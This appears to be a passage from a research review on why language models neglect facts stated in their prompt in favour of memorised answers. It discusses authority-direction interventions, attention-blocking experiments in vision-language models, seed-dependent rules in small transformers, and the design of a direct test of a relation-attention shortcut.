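The score was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30% to 68% of the effect of authority. But the score adds the results of both exchanges, so complete success would give 200%, not 100%. On average, then, one exchange reproduced about 15% to 35% of the effect.

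Random directions had almost no effect. Controls matched to the natural variation in the model's states were a stricter test. The authority direction had a clearly larger effect than these controls in Qwen, but in Llama and OLMo its effect only slightly exceeded that of the strongest controls of one type, so the evidence for those models is weaker.

Finding a signal in a model does not show that the signal affects the model's output. Shih and colleagues learned an authority direction from facts about US states and tested it on facts about countries, then did the reverse. The direction distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in both cases. However, swapping the values along it changed how often the model followed the prompt by at most 1.4 and 3.8 percentage points in the two cases, while the authority wording made a difference of 45 to 49 points. The swaps affected one layer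 at a time, so changing several layers together might have a larger effect.

Even if attention to the relation perfectly predicted which prompts a model would neglect, it might not cause the neglect.

### Blocking the path from the subject to the text

The closest thing to a direct test of attention's role used models that process images as well as text. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave these models a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture, and then a question. They used only subjects that the models could recognise and facts that the models could recall without the false statement.

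Most of the models gave the memorised answer more often for pictures than for names. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time after a name and 83% of the time after a picture. The difference varied between models and relations, and was small or reversed in Gemma-3-27B.

To find the cause, the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement but left all other attention unchanged. For names, this shifted the models strongly towards the memorised answer, but most of the shift disappeared when the researchers also restored the original outputs of the MLPs at the subject's tokens. So those MLPs contribute less to the memorised answer when a name's tokens attend to the false statement. Blocking the same attention had little effect for pictures. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the models identify what is in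 a picture too late for this suppression to work.

This is good evidence that attention can affect whether a model uses its prompt, but the attention was at the subject's tokens, not the last position. The relation words were in the question, which came after the name or picture, so the subject's tokens could not have attended to them. When the suppression failed, the models recalled the correct memorised fact about the subject and gave that instead of using the prompt. The relation shortcut is a different failure, in which a model neglects the subject.

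### Equal accuracy, different rules

Another difficulty is that models trained in the same way can differ in how they resolve conflicts. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers, each with 26 million parameters, on texts that assign values to invented items. In each text, an item's old value appeared several times before its new value appeared once, and the model had to give the new value.

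In these texts, a model can always answer correctly by choosing either the most recent value or the one that appears least often. All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy, so their scores did not show which rule they had learned.

Liao and Liang separated the rules by changing the earlier statements so that the old value appeared once and the new value several times. They left the last statement, and therefore the right answer, unchanged. A model that selects the rarest value should now favour the old one. For each model, they measured the share of 400 edited texts in which its preference shifted toward the old value.

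They trained three models on each of 25 versions of the data, changing only the random seed. In 13 versions, the share differed by more than 30 percentage points between the three models. In the most extreme case, it was 10% in one model, 48% in another and 98% in the third. Studying only the first of these models would have led to a confident conclusion about what it learned from the data, and studying only the third would have led to the opposite conclusion. Across seeds, models consistently learned to retrieve values much sooner when the old value appeared more often.

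In the restricted PopQA sets of Ghosal and colleagues, the answer to every training question about occupations was "actor". Answering from the relation gave the same result as answering from the subject, so the training data favoured neither. Training experiments on the relation shortcut therefore need several runs with different random seeds. Models finetuned from the same pretrained weights may vary less than tiny models trained from scratch, but this needs to be measured.

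### Does attention to the relation explain neglect of the prompt?

The evidence gives little reason to think that a model that neglects its prompt generally neglects the subject too. Such a model typically gives the memorised answer, and the conflict tests showed that this answer depends on the subject.

The experiments on attention heads also point to other causes. Some heads read the planted answer and suppress it, and information from the statement may reach the subject's tokens too late to stop the usual recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), drawing on earlier research, names two more: heads that attend to the text but fail to retain its information while the model writes its answer, and MLPs that overwrite that information with stored knowledge. None of these causes requires the last position to attend too much to the relation.

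The shortcut could still matter in narrower cases, such as when a model has stored little about a country and the prompt gives the capitals of several. Weak attention to the country's name might then lead the model to copy the wrong capital.

None of these studies measured attention to the relation, changed only that attention, and checked whether the model then used its prompt differently. So the explanation is untested, and the evidence against it is indirect.

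### What a direct test would need

The prompts would have to be designed so that each possible error produces a different answer. For example, a prompt might state that Poland's capital is Kraków and Japan's is Osaka, then end with "The capital of Poland is". "Kraków" would mean that the model used the right statement, "Osaka" that it matched only the relation, "Warsaw" that it relied on memory, and "Paris" that it defaulted to a common answer. The test would need both facts the model recalls well and facts it recalls poorly, in several wordings.

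For each head, the experimenter would first measure how much attention the last position gives to the subject and the relation in the question, and what each contributes to the possible answers. The experimenter would need to treat the attention sink separately. If the shortcut explains neglect, a low share of attention to the subject should predict neglect in new prompts, even among facts the model knows equally well.

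The next step would be to move some weight from the relation to the subject in the relevant heads, without changing the weights on the planted answers or any other tokens. If a head gives "capital" 0.30 and "Poland" 0.10, the experimenter could change both to 0.20. Taking the new weights from prompts that the model did follow would keep them realistic. As a control, the experimenter could move the same amount of weight between two irrelevant tokens, or in randomly chosen heads.

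Indirect routes would complicate this step. The word "capital" comes before "Poland" in the question but after the planted statement about Poland, so it can pick up information about the country from that statement. The experimenter would have to block that route or measure how much information it carries.

If the shortcut explains why the model neglects its prompt, moving attention to "Poland" should make "Kraków" more likely and "Osaka" and "Paris" less likely. If "Warsaw" becomes more likely instead, attending more to the subject has strengthened the influence of memory, and this remedy for the shortcut would make the model neglect its prompt more.
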